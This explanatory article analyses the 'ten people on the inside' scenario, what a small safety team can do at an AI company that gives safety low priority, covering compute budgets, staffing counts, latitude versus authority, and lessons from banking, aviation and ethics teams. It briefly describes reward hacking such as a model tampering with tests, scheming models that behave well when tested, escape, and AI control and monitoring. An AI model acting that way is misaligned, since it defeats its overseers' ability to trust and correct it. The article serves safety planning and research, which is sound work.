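# What a Few Safety Staff Can Accomplish Inside an AI Company That Gives Safety Low Priority

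## What is the "ten people on the inside" scenario?

Most of the few companies that train the most capable AI systems employ some staff to keep those systems from causing a catastrophe. What these staff can achieve depends heavily on whether the company's leaders share their worry. In the "ten people on the inside" scenario, about ten employees take the danger seriously while the company around them has other priorities. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an organisation that studies how to get useful work out of AI models that nobody can fully trust, described this scenario in his January 2025 blog post *Ten people on the inside*. He names no company and offers no data. The post is a planning exercise, based on the premise that somebody should work out in advance what those ten people ought to do.

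### Models, training and internal use

The AI models these companies build are networks of simple calculating units, and the strength of each connection between units is a number called a *model weight*. Anyone who copies a trained model's weights has the model. During *training*, software shows the model an example, measures how far its output falls short, adjusts the weights to shrink the error, and repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. This first stage of training, called pre-training, runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A company needs computing power, usually called *compute*, both to train its models and to run them, so teams inside the company compete for it.

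Post-training then refines the model for particular uses. A central technique is *reinforcement learning*, in which a person or a program scores the model's attempts and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. The score is only a proxy for what the developer wants, so a model can earn a high score without doing the task as intended, which is called *reward hacking*. For example, a coding model scored on passing tests may learn to tamper with the tests. Many recent models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. *Monitorability* is the extent to which people can tell from that text what a model is doing and why.

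Reward hacking is a fairly mild form of *misalignment*, which means an AI system pursuing goals or behaving in ways its developers did not intend. *Scheming* is a narrower and worse form, in which a model hides its misaligned aims so that it can achieve them later. Ordinary misalignment tends to show up in testing, but a schemer would behave well in tests because bad behaviour would lead its developers to retrain it. A clean test record is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

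*Internal deployment* is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before public release and sometimes without one. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect the world's most advanced systems to be used this way first, because researchers' labour is the scarcest and most valuable that an AI company can automate. They note that Google was already using AI to write more than a quarter of its new code in 2024. The internal version of a model may have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the public one. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), such systems can modify code, call on other AI systems and launch training runs, without the public scrutiny that pushes companies to fix a product once its faults are visible.

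One outcome Stix and colleagues most fear is that a company unknowingly uses a scheming model for its own research, where the model could gather resources and influence unobserved. They concede that little is publicly known about how companies use their models internally, so this is an inference from incentives, not an observed pattern. They also urge companies to extend their *safety frameworks*, the published rules on which capabilities trigger which safeguards, to cover internal use explicitly. A company that does not take misalignment seriously has little reason to do so voluntarily.

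### Four levels of caution

Shlegeris sorts AI developers by the resources and the will they bring to misalignment, and he ends up with four regimes.

The most careful is the "safety case" regime. A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In his description, the developer wants less than a 1% chance that its AIs escape during the first year of deployment, and less than 5% even if the model tries pretty hard to subvert the safety measures. An AI escapes, roughly, when it gets itself running somewhere its developer no longer controls it. The developer can use evidence that the model is probably well-behaved to meet the 1% standard, but not the 5% standard, which assumes the model is fighting back. If the safeguards only just met the 5% standard, and a model that wasn't trying to escape never did, the developer would have to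 put the odds of a determined attempt below one in five to bring the overall risk under 1%.

Shlegeris thinks competitive pressure will probably keep companies from holding themselves to this, though he agrees with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that it is a useful hypothetical. The numbers also cover only escape over one year, so they would not include a model that stayed where it was and quietly sabotaged safety research.

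The next scenario is the "rushed reasonable developer", a company that does care but is in too much of a hurry to put measures in place carefully or err on the side of caution. He regards this scenario as much riskier and more realistic.

The "rushed unreasonable developer" is in the same hurry, but it is also incompetent at implementing safety measures and unwilling to put much effort into them. Ten able employees can supply a fair amount of the missing competence, but they have to work around the unwillingness.

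In the last regime, "existential war," a developer is fighting a hostile nation or AI systems and regards defeat as no better than an AI takeover. Such a developer would rationally take far greater risks with its own models. Shlegeris mentions this regime mainly for completeness, and the ten employees work at the rushed unreasonable developer.

### The company and the ten

The company in the scenario pays lip service to AI risk in general and occasionally talks about the dangers of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. But it does not take misalignment seriously, and perhaps takes scheming least seriously of all. A company could therefore fit the description even if it had a published safety framework and a respectable record on other harms.

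Shlegeris gives two reasons for planning around such an unpromising case. He thinks it pretty likely that, if very capable AI arrives soon, at least some of the competing companies will have no more political will for safety than this. He also thinks the situation can be improved substantially. He objects that too much safety planning assumes a responsible developer with a comfortable lead. His view of how likely the scenario is remains one informed person's judgement, and it favours the kind of research his own organisation does. He more or less acknowledges this when he calls the scenario an important part of the motivation for that work. The weaker claim, that some serious developer will at some point have staff in this position, is much easier to defend.

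The number ten is approximate, and the argument would change little with twenty or thirty people. In principle, the ten have the same options as the safety staff of a responsible company, and *Ten people on the inside* lists three of them.

They can produce concrete evidence of risk. A documented case of the company's own model deceiving users or evading a safeguard could persuade colleagues and executives who were unmoved by general arguments. Such evidence reduces risk only if someone acts on it, but producing it is the one line of work that could increase the team's budget and authority.

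They can implement safety measures that make the AI less likely to escape or cause some other large problem. He focuses on these measures because he works on them. They do not require anyone to know the model's real goals, but they have to keep working for as long as the company relies on models it cannot be sure are trustworthy.

They can also do alignment research aimed at producing a model that people would be as comfortable as possible deferring to. This would matter later, when AI systems do most of the technical work and humans can no longer check it all. If the research succeeded, the company could rely much less on the safety measures. It is also the hardest of the three to finish on a small budget, and a trustworthy model helps only if the company chooses to use it instead of a faster one.

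### Why measures must be cheap and unobtrusive

Shlegeris imagines the company as a "do-ocracy", where whoever does a piece of work largely decides how it goes. Many start-ups run this way. The ten have a fair amount of freedom to build what they like, but they must be careful not to cause trouble because they have almost no political capital. They keep their jobs by making it "easier for the company to let them do their thing than to fire them".

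The ten people's measures have to use few resources. Shlegeris sometimes pictures the team with 3% of the company's compute, a share that several readers of the post thought far too generous. If a measure needs more than the team's share, the rest has to come from another team, and the decision passes to leaders who do not believe in the problem. People in the field use the term *alignment tax* for the money, speed or performance given up to make a model safe. A company like this one will not notice a small tax but will refuse a large one.

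The measures must also impose very little *compliance overhead*, the extra work that a safety measure creates for people outside the safety team. Shlegeris expects the company to roll back techniques that make other people's work harder. For example, an engineer whose work has slowed down might complain to a manager with a deadline that the leadership cares about. Nobody of equal rank would defend the safety measure, and removing it might take only one small change to the code.

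Small burdens also add up faster than the people imposing them tend to realise. If a new rule takes each of a company's thousand researchers five minutes a day, that comes to about 83 hours daily, or roughly ten full-time jobs, which is as much labour as the whole safety team provides. To a sceptical executive, the team now uses twice as much of the company's labour.

A proposal may use little compute but irritate colleagues, or the reverse. Requiring two people to approve every training run uses almost no compute but irritates everyone who trains models. Having a second AI model review everything the first one did overnight irritates nobody, but it could use a great deal of compute if the second model is as large as the first.

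The compliance constraint applies only where the ten's work affects other teams. They can build systems as complex as they like if only they have to operate them. Thinking this through made Shlegeris more enthusiastic about *AI control*, the study of measures that limit the harm a model can do even if it is scheming. Monitoring is a standard example. The safety team could record what the company's AI agents do, have a weaker and more trusted model flag suspicious actions, and investigate the flags themselves. Other staff would hardly notice this system, but they would notice if it held up each action until a human approved it. He thinks a single team can handle the complexity of many control techniques, though not all, in this way.

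All of this depends on the company being a do-ocracy. The safety staff would lose their freedom to act in a company where every change to a shared system needs several sign-offs. Some readers of the post also doubted that any useful measure has no effect on other people's work.

### One irresponsible leader, or one careless company among several

The scenario comes in two versions, and they call for different behaviour both from the ten and from everyone who wants to help them.

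Shlegeris considers two situations. In the first, a single company is clearly ahead in AI capabilities and is careless about safety, which he finds pretty plausible. In the second, many companies deploy powerful AI at about the same time and at least some of them are careless, which he finds very likely. The second is more likely partly because any of several companies could be the careless one. As an illustration, if each of five companies independently had a 30% chance of being this careless, a sole leader drawn from the five would be careless 30% of the time, while at least one of the five would be careless 83% of the time. In reality the chances are not independent, because the same competitive pressures act on all the companies. The true gap is therefore probably smaller, but the second situation is still more likely.

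If the careless company is the leader, its models are the most likely to be dangerous, and what other companies do about their own weaker models matters less. Shlegeris suggests that responsible companies lagging behind should then perhaps prioritize safety research that the leader can import over reducing the risks of their own deployments. Much of the ten insiders' value may therefore come from identifying good outside techniques, adapting them to the company's systems and getting them installed. Shlegeris expects far more people worried about catastrophic risk to work outside such a company than inside it, so the potential supply of outside research is large. But ten people with a tiny budget can't use a technique that depends on another company's private tools or takes fifty engineers to run.

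If the careless company is one of several with equally good models, Shlegeris thinks the ten should concentrate on keeping it from causing a catastrophe. They could also use its powerful AI to produce things that help everybody, such as published safety research, but he advises against this because people at other companies can do the same work with more support. That reason doesn't apply if the company is well ahead of its competitors, since its staff may have AI that nobody else has. He does not say how the ten should then divide their time, which would be a hard choice with so few people.

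Both versions are far from the situation that more hopeful plans assume, in which the leading company is responsible, is one to twelve months ahead of its rivals, and has leaders who would make large sacrifices to avoid an AI takeover. That company can pause at a capability level it chooses and use most of its lead to make its existing models trustworthy before letting them build their successors. Even so, it would be running a serious risk, because a few months is little time for a problem this large. The ten employees cannot pause anything, so any safeguard they want on the next model has to be ready when the company decides to go ahead with it. This is why Shlegeris asks researchers to develop safety techniques now that need few resources.

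## How many people, how much compute and how much authority do such teams have?

For her March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Parmy Olson asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI (now also called SpaceXAI) about their safety staffing. None gave a number. Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, then made an estimate for her from public sources. It identified 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy, about 3.4% of the more than 11,000 employees at the four companies.

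### Counting the staff

The column also ran in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, where Olson explains how Glass.ai counted safety staff. The firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people doing safety-related work, which included aligning AI tools with human values, keeping them secure and making sure they don't drive users into psychosis. To give the companies the benefit of the doubt, it also counted people with generic titles such as "member of technical staff", people who report flaws for a bounty, and fellows on temporary contracts.

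The estimate could be too high because it includes bounty hunters and temporary fellows, or too low because, as Olson acknowledges, it misses employees who say little about their work online. For the ten-person scenario, the breadth of the definition matters more, because safety work includes jobs such as protecting users' mental health, which would not stop a scheming model. The number of people at these companies who work on misalignment must be smaller than 373, possibly much smaller.

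OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low, but again declined to supply their own. Anthropic said the estimate of 119 safety staff "materially understates" the number of people whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI, because safety is part of all its key teams. OpenAI said its safety teams were large and growing. Google DeepMind described an extensive team contributing across the company. These objections are plausible, but nobody outside the companies can check them. xAI did not respond to requests for comment.

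The figures for the other companies are less reliable. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an online summary of the column, gives roughly 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, but neither figure appears in the column as Mint ran it. If both came from the same count, subtracting them would leave about 50 people at Google DeepMind, which has a workforce of about 4,000, but this is only a rough guess because it mixes sources. If the xAI figure is even approximately right, one serious developer already has fewer safety staff than Shlegeris's imaginary company.

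There seems to be no comparable count of safety staff for Meta or any of the leading Chinese developers. The nearest substitute is Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies' safety practices but doesn't measure the size of their safety teams. It moved Meta up from sixth place to fourth and xAI down from fourth to seventh, and it gave failing grades to xAI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral.

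These numbers can also change quickly. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported a former researcher's claim that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left by August 2024. In October 2026 the lead writer of OpenAI's safety reports resigned and the company fired three safety researchers, according to *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by the blogger thezvi. Late in 2026, by contrast, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees onto safety projects and was reassigning 100 more, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI Redirect Resources to AI Safety Amid Revenue Losses*, from the news aggregator HeadTopics. If Glass.ai's figure of 119 was close, those 100 alone would nearly double Anthropic's safety staff.

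A small team can have a large effect when leadership wants its work. Olson notes that a core team of roughly a dozen people did most of DeepMind's protein-folding work, which won a Nobel Prize, and that one person was the primary author of the 84-page document of moral guidelines that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. The ten employees in the scenario are a group of similar size, but they lack that backing.

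### What share of the compute?

Readers of *Ten people on the inside* debated the 3% of company compute that Shlegeris gives his team. The simplest estimate is based on headcount: if ten of the company's roughly 1,000 researchers work on safety, they might expect 1%. The commenter who made this calculation had also persuaded Shlegeris to use the higher number. The commenter expected the team to get somewhat more than its headcount share for the parts of its work that would look reasonable to people who don't worry about misalignment, such as monitoring how staff use the company's models or fine-tuning a model to give forecasts and advice.

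Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, also started at 1% but lowered his estimate to about 0.3%, or perhaps 1% for an unusually well-chosen group. He reasoned that safety staff need less compute than the teams that build more capable models, and that their projects should be worth less to the company than its other researchers' work, since otherwise those researchers would be doing them. The second reason isn't conclusive, because companies do overlook useful work. But budgets follow what leaders believe is useful, which favours his lower figure.

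Another reader suggested taking 3% of any estimate of a developer's spending on compute and asking whether a careless company would give its safety staff that much money. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026). Three per cent of that is about $269 million in six months, or nearly $27 million for each of the ten staff. An executive indifferent to safety seems very unlikely to approve that.

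Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, measures how much of the company's compute goes to safety. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development during one week in July went to safety work. For AI-driven research and development, the share was about 12%. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative and cautions that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on compute, as Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* noted. One week is a small sample, and Anthropic chose the method itself.

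Anthropic's 6% is a share of research compute only, while Shlegeris's 3% is a share of all compute, including the chips that serve customers. If research took half of Anthropic's compute, that 6% would be 3% of the total. The careless company Shlegeris describes would then give ten people the same share that Anthropic gives to all of its safety work.

If 119 people used 6% of the research compute, ten of them would use about 0.5% of it, or 0.25% of the total on the same assumption, which is close to Shah's estimate. The inputs are rough. Anthropic says that 119 is too low, and a higher number would reduce the share per person, while a less conservative compute estimate would raise it. Still, a company that cares less about safety than Anthropic would presumably give each person less, so 0.3% looks like a better planning figure than 3%.

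### What the chips could pay for

Suppose the company has 500,000 AI chips and pre-training one of its leading models takes 50,000 of them for 60 days. The table shows what each share would mean for a team of ten. The last column applies the same share to Anthropic's bill.

| Share of compute | Chips | Chips per person | Time to pre-train a full-scale model | Time for a run with a tenth of the compute | Share of Anthropic's bill, first half of 2026 |
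|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 15,000 | 1,500 | 200 days | 20 days | $269 million |
| 1% | 5,000 | 500 | 600 days | 60 days | $90 million |
| 0.3% | 1,500 | 150 | 2,000 days | 200 days | $27 million |

None of these shares would let the team train its own version of the company's best model in time to be useful, even if it used its chips for nothing else. With 15,000 chips, it could train a much smaller model from scratch every few weeks, for example to test whether removing certain material from the training data changes how the model behaves. With 5,000, it could do one such run every two months if it dropped everything else, so it would probably spend most of its time modifying existing models. With 1,500, it couldn't realistically train models from scratch unless they were very small.

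Monitoring depends less on a huge compute budget. Say the company runs AI agents for its own staff on 25,000 chips, and the safety team checks their work with a smaller model that uses a tenth as much compute. Checking everything once would take 2,500 chips. A team with 5,000 chips could do that and keep half of them for research. A team with 1,500 could check 60% of the agents' work, or switch to an even smaller monitor and check all of it less carefully. A team with 15,000 could use a monitor that needs more than half as much compute as the agents.

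Even the smallest budget pays for a good deal of research if the experiments are small. In one Anthropic demonstration, AI agents ran an open-ended safety research project for roughly $18,000 in compute, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. At that price, 0.3% of Anthropic's bill would have paid for about eight such projects a day. This is presumably why Shah, who expects that people can do useful safety work with 0.3%, did not think the disagreement over shares mattered much.

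### OpenAI's 20% promise

A promised share of compute is useful only while the company provides it. In 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and promised to devote 20% of its computing power to safety research. Within a year OpenAI had dissolved the team, and Sutskever and Leike had left.

The promise was also smaller than it sounds. A reader of Shlegeris's post recalled it as "20% to date over four years", which would make it a share of the compute OpenAI had already secured, not of what it bought later. If a company sets aside a fifth of its current chips and then triples its fleet every year, those chips fall to less than 1% of the fleet in the fourth year and provide 2% of the compute the company uses over the four years. If the fleet only doubles each year, the four-year share is about 5%. The reader thought Shlegeris's 3% was probably more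 than OpenAI had promised, which is true if the fleet triples each year but not if it doubles. The reader also said that OpenAI withdrew the compute.

OpenAI later made a smaller shift after a series of security incidents. In September 2026 its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told MIT Technology Review that the company had moved 5% to 10% of its compute from training new models to safety work, according to HeadTopics. The total going to safety may be higher, since Chen's figure covers only the compute that was moved. But the shift took a crisis that the whole company could see, and the company's top leaders made the decision.

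A promised percentage of compute is therefore a poor basis for a small team's plans. It is safer to choose projects that could continue on a tenth of the expected budget, and to run the experiments that need the most compute while the chips are available.

### Authority and latitude

Safety staff can influence a company through authority or latitude. *Authority* is formal power over other people's decisions, such as the power to veto a training run or block a model's release. *Latitude* is the freedom to build things that nobody asked for. In Shlegeris's do-ocracy, the ten safety staff have latitude but no authority.

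Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents shows the difference between latitude and authority. In August 2026 about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and an online monitor checked every action before it was taken. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000. A separate offline system reviewed the agents' work afterwards and sent about 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers. A team with latitude but no authority could build something like the offline system if it could read the logs, and 50 cases a week would be only five each for ten people. The online monitor can block engineers' work, so someone with authority has to require it.

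Having many safety staff does not guarantee authority either. Olson wrote in Mint that former employees of the big developers said they had rarely seen a company hold back a model over safety concerns. When Anthropic later delayed training its next model by six weeks, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the decision.

Latitude is easier to get than authority, and also easier to lose. To take away a safety team's veto, a company has to change a written rule, and somebody may object. Because nobody formally grants latitude, it can disappear without being revoked, through a decision about something else, such as who may read which logs or which manager a person reports to.

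The end of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team is an example of the second kind of decision. The team had seven members in a company of about 4,500, and its task was to make sure that the company's work benefits humanity. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026) reports that OpenAI disbanded the team in February 2026, after 16 months, and reassigned its members. Its leader, Josh Achiam, became "chief futurist", studying how the world will change in response to AI. The parallel is loose because the team did not build technical safeguards. But a team's members can all keep their jobs and still lose the ability to decide together what to work on. If a company spread the ten over ten product teams, each person would report to a manager with product deadlines, and no one would be responsible for maintaining the tools they had built together.

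Information silos also reduce the safety staff's latitude. Suppose twelve teams run AI agents and each keeps its own logs. In an open company, the safety staff can write one program that reads all the logs, but in a siloed one they need permission from each team, and any team can refuse or not reply. One reader of Shlegeris's post pointed out that the safety staff might then have to ask somebody on each risky team to do the auditing, so it would take those teams' time as well as the safety staff's.

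That reader imagined a company restricting information on purpose. Shah replied that poor information flow is the default in any fast-moving organisation of more than 1,000 people, and that companies have to work just to keep it tolerable. He would bet that more Anthropic and OpenAI employees would agree with this than disagree, though he said he might be overgeneralising from Google. If he is right, the ten will spend much of their time finding out what other teams are doing, even if nobody is hiding anything. Access they arrange early, while the company is still small, may help them more than a later increase in compute.

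The same reader raised two possibilities that would be harder to work around. The company might decide that people who worry about misalignment cause trouble and stop hiring them, so the team of ten would shrink to eight and then five as people leave. Or AI might automate so much of the research that a small trusted group could build the most advanced systems in secret, perhaps because the leadership fears leaks. The safety staff could then have access to everything else in the company but know nothing about its most dangerous project.

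## How do low-priority safety and compliance staff gain influence in other industries?

Banks, airlines, factories and hospitals have long employed people to prevent harms that their colleagues aren't rewarded for preventing. Organisational researchers have studied how such staff get others to listen, and accident investigators have recorded what happened when they were ignored. The parallel with the ten employees is imperfect because most of the people in these studies had an official role that the company had to take somewhat seriously, often because a regulator expected it, and most of the dangers they worried about had already hurt someone.

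Ethics and compliance officers, who work to keep employees within the law and the company's own standards of conduct, are probably the closest match. *Legitimating the legitimate* (Treviño et al., 2014) is a grounded theory study of their work. Companies created the role partly in response to scandals, and hired most of these officers to help answer doubts from outside. The officers then had to defend the legitimacy of their job inside the company. Safety staff could easily face the same problem at a company that pays lip service to AI risk, because the company gets much of the outside benefit merely by employing them.

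In the University of Kansas' *Ethics and compliance officers face challenges to their legitimacy, study finds* (2017), Niki den Nieuwenboer, who worked on the study, said some managers find ethical questions "harder to talk about and more easily ignored" than questions about profit. Officers who impose expectations on colleagues also come across as a threat and feel threatened in return, according to *Growth Through Ethical Role Identity Work*, by den Nieuwenboer, Treviño and colleagues. Such an officer might well fall back on citing rules, which would make colleagues even warier.

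Safety professionals in heavy industry face a similar tension. *Benefactor or burden* (Provan, Dekker and Rae, 2018) describes interviews with safety staff at an energy company who were caught between contradictory roles. They were torn between relying on relationships and on formal authority, and between using interpersonal skill and technical knowledge. An earlier literature review, *Bureaucracy, influence and beliefs* (Provan, Dekker and Rae, 2017), identified 25 factors that shape the job and four ways safety staff deal with the rest of an organisation: challenge, authority, influence and alliance. The ten employees have no authority and can risk very little challenge, so they must rely mostly on influence and alliance.

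### Tools that other people want to use

The most encouraging evidence comes from two British banks, called Saxon and Anglo in the study. Their risk management groups had the same influence on paper, but Saxon's did critical work throughout the bank while Anglo's had little visibility outside its own specialism. *How experts gain influence* (Mikes, Hall and Millo, 2013) attributes the difference to four skills. Saxon's risk managers kept looking for important issues where they could apply a risk management perspective, and they built tools, such as quarterly risk reports, that spread their way of thinking. They also worked business managers' ideas into those tools and made sure everybody could understand the results. Anglo's risk managers were good at only some of these skills.

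*How do risk managers become influential?* (Hall, Mikes and Millo, 2014) draws on five years of fieldwork at two UK banks. It argues that earlier accounting research paid too much attention to organisational charts and personal connections, and finds that adopting, adapting and redesigning tools is central to how specialists compete for decision makers' attention.

Saxon's risk managers accepted suggestions from business managers but kept control of how the tools worked and how the bank used them. When a small team's report is widely used, people who would never have asked for the team's opinion see its categories, even in meetings the team doesn't attend. Keeping control of the report is important because another department that takes it over can remove the inconvenient parts.

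Two banks are a small sample, and the researchers explained the difference after they could see which group had done better. Saxon's executives may simply have been more receptive. Mikes and her co-authors also cautioned that an expert group's role has to fit the organisation's strategy and structure, and a group can't change those by writing better reports. A manager may rely on a risk report every quarter and still approve a loan against its advice.

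### Getting an issue onto the leaders' agenda

Tools spread a way of thinking, but somebody still has to persuade leaders that a particular problem deserves their time. Organisational researchers call this *issue selling*. *Selling Issues to Top Management* (Dutton and Ashford, 1993) defines it as behaviour meant to affect others' attention to and understanding of an issue. The paper focuses on middle managers two or three levels below the chief executive, at the stage when an organisation is still deciding what its problems are. It offers propositions for others to test, not findings.

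At a nonprofit hospital, 42 midlevel managers described times when they had tried to draw top managers' attention to an issue, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Issue Selling in the Organization*. From 82 such accounts, *Moves that matter* (Dutton, Ashford and colleagues, 2001) concluded that packaging, involvement and timing were important, along with knowledge of the organisation. For example, a manager who wants more nurses on the night shift could package the request as a matter of patient safety or as a way to avoid lawsuits. She could also involve a senior doctor before approaching the finance director, and wait for the month when the hospital sets its budget.

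These accounts record what managers believed worked, which may differ from what did. *Reading the wind* (Dutton, Ashford and colleagues, 1997) reports two studies of how middle managers decide whether to raise an issue. The managers most often named top management's willingness to listen and a supportive culture as signs that it was a good time to raise one. The scenario's company offers neither on misalignment, so the ten would do better to start with managers below the top level.

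The most useful allies are line managers, who run the teams that build and sell the product. They control schedules and budgets, and an executive who discounts a warning from the safety team may listen to the same warning from the head of a product group. A line manager needs his own reason to help, though. He might want fewer embarrassing failures, for example, without having any view on scheming.

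Debra Meyerson and Maureen Scully described a longer-term version of this approach in their 1995 paper on "tempered radicals", people committed both to their organisation and to a cause at odds with its dominant culture. The paper draws on interviews, conversations, personal reflections and archival reports. It describes how such people pursue small wins, limited changes that they can finish and that show them who will help and who will resist. They also keep up ties with outsiders who share the cause, partly because years of compromise can wear down their commitment to it.

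Small wins suit a team without political capital, but they work better on some problems than others. A series of modest improvements to a company's hiring practices makes it fairer, but a similar series may do little for the security of an AI system if one hole remains open.

### A line to the board

Managers facing a deadline can still overrule safety staff who have tools and allies. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA against launching Challenger the next morning. They feared that the unusually cold weather in the forecast would make the rubber O-rings too stiff to seal the rockets' joints. NASA managers disputed the advice, and Thiokol's managers, after discussing it among themselves, recommended launch. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven people aboard died.

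Thiokol's engineers had worried about the space shuttle's booster seals for months before the Challenger launch, and members of a small team working on the seals had complained that they couldn't get the resources they needed. Hot gas had got past seals on an earlier cold launch, but also on a warm one, so managers could argue that the data were inconclusive. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster found that nobody had invited a safety representative to the pre-launch discussion. The senior officials who approved the launch did not know that Thiokol had at first advised against it.

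A formal role would not necessarily have helped the ten engineers. The US Federal Aviation Administration lets some Boeing employees check Boeing's designs on its behalf, which gives them legal authority the engineers lacked, but Boeing still pays and manages them. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of these employees reported feeling undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A committee of the US House of Representatives obtained the survey while investigating the two 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people. Boeing also had a commercial reason to avoid changes that would require pilots to train in a simulator, since it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the new model required such training.

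The best numbers on the value of independence come from banking. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 publicly listed US bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the American banking system's assets at the end of 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009, they scored the strength of each bank's risk management on six points:

- whether the bank had a chief risk officer;
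- whether that person was an executive officer;
- whether that person was among the five highest-paid executives;
- how the risk officer's pay compared with the chief executive's;
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had financial experience;
- whether the committee met more often than the average.

They compared this score with each bank's *tail risk*, the average fall in its share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. The sample average was 4.7%. When a bank's score was one standard deviation higher, a fairly typical difference between banks, its tail risk the following year was 5.4% to 13.2% lower, depending on the statistical model. For an average bank, that would mean a fall of about 4.1% to 4.4% on those days instead of 4.7%. The reduction is modest, but it held up when the researchers compared each bank with itself in other years.

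Cautious banks may simply choose both safer business and stronger risk officers. Ellul and Yerramilli concluded from further tests that changes in a bank's appetite for risk could not explain the whole result, but they admitted that the two explanations are very difficult to separate. They also considered whether banks appoint risk managers without real power merely to satisfy supervisors. The average result is evidence against this as a general rule, but it surely happened at some banks. Every bank in the sample had a chief risk officer by 2008, but this did not prevent the financial crisis. Across all years, banks had a chief risk officer in 81% of the yearly records, but one with executive rank in only 40%.

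This evidence is mostly about rank and access to the board, which the ten safety staff lack. Leaders grant these, and the banks were slow to do so. The share of banks with a risk officer among their five highest-paid executives rose from 11% in 1994 to 44% in 2009.

### Channels for reporting problems

A company that won't give safety staff a seat near the board may still run a hotline for employees to report misconduct. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies. Companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits.

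*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), the two researchers' summary of an earlier version of the paper, reports that when a company's use of its internal reporting system was one standard deviation higher, it had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements. Its employees did not go to regulators more often. Executives who take an increase in reports as a sign of more problems therefore seem to be wrong, at least on average.

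Better-run companies probably encourage reports and also attract fewer lawsuits, so a careless company could not count on the same benefit from installing a hotline. Stubben and Welch found that companies with weaker governance used their reporting systems less. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) studied lawsuits under the False Claims Act, a US law that lets private individuals sue over fraud against the government, and found that only half of the whistleblowers had reported the problem internally before going to regulators. Whistleblowers were less likely to report internally at companies with weaker governance, and those companies were also less likely to investigate and more likely to retaliate.

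Hotlines also deal mainly with past misconduct, such as theft, harassment or false accounting. An engineer who suspects that next year's model will behave badly has no incident to report.

### Outside rules and recent disasters

Outside rules can give safety staff standing that their company never chose to give them. Mikes noted in *Risk Management at Crunch Time* that Basel II, an international agreement on how much capital banks must hold, raised the standard of compliance and broadened risk managers' responsibilities. Ellul and Yerramilli found that risk management strengthened more in 2000 than in any other year they studied, shortly after a 1999 law loosened restrictions on American banks and after the Russian financial crisis of 1998. They could not say how much each event contributed.

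Risk management grew stronger across the banking industry after 1999, apparently because of the 1998 crisis. But banks with large losses in that crisis strengthened theirs no more than other banks did, and their risk management scores stayed lower through 2009.

Accusations against a particular company seem to work better. *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* (2017) used US government records of employee whistleblower cases to compare accused companies with similar ones. The accused companies cut their financial misreporting and aggressive tax practices for at least two years. An allegation names one company and may lead to an investigation, whereas a market crash affects everyone and lets each bank blame somebody else.

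### Ethics teams in technology companies

The evidence closest to AI safety is about staff whom technology companies assigned to build ethics into their AI products. Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed such workers for their 2023 paper *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* and found a gap between what the companies' policies promised and what their teams did.

The workers described three obstacles. Companies prioritised product launches, so ethical concerns had to compete with release dates. Companies also rewarded progress on metrics, and ethics is hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations disrupted the relationships and knowledge the workers depended on. As a result, individuals took considerable personal risk when they raised a concern, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds.

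Reorganisation is an obstacle that the banking research would not lead readers to expect. Saxon's risk managers had time to build relationships with managers who presumably stayed in their jobs, but in a technology company, a sympathetic head of a product group may move to another role within months. A tool that people use every day is more likely to remain in use after its supporter moves on, provided the safety team still has someone to maintain it.

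### Speed, and dangers without a precedent

The ten may have only months, and the disaster they most fear has not yet happened. The table therefore compares the five main sources of influence on how quickly they work and whether they work before a disaster. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence above, since no researcher has tested these mechanisms against each other.

| Source of influence | Can ten people start it themselves? | Could it work within months? | Does it work for a danger nobody has seen? |
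|---|---|---|---|
| A tool that other teams rely on | Yes | Yes, if it is small and useful from the first day | Only if it covers imagined cases as well as past ones |
| Allies among line managers | Yes | Yes, until the next reorganisation | Partly, for measures that also serve the managers' own goals |
| A reporting line to the board | No | Rarely | Yes, if the directors are willing to listen |
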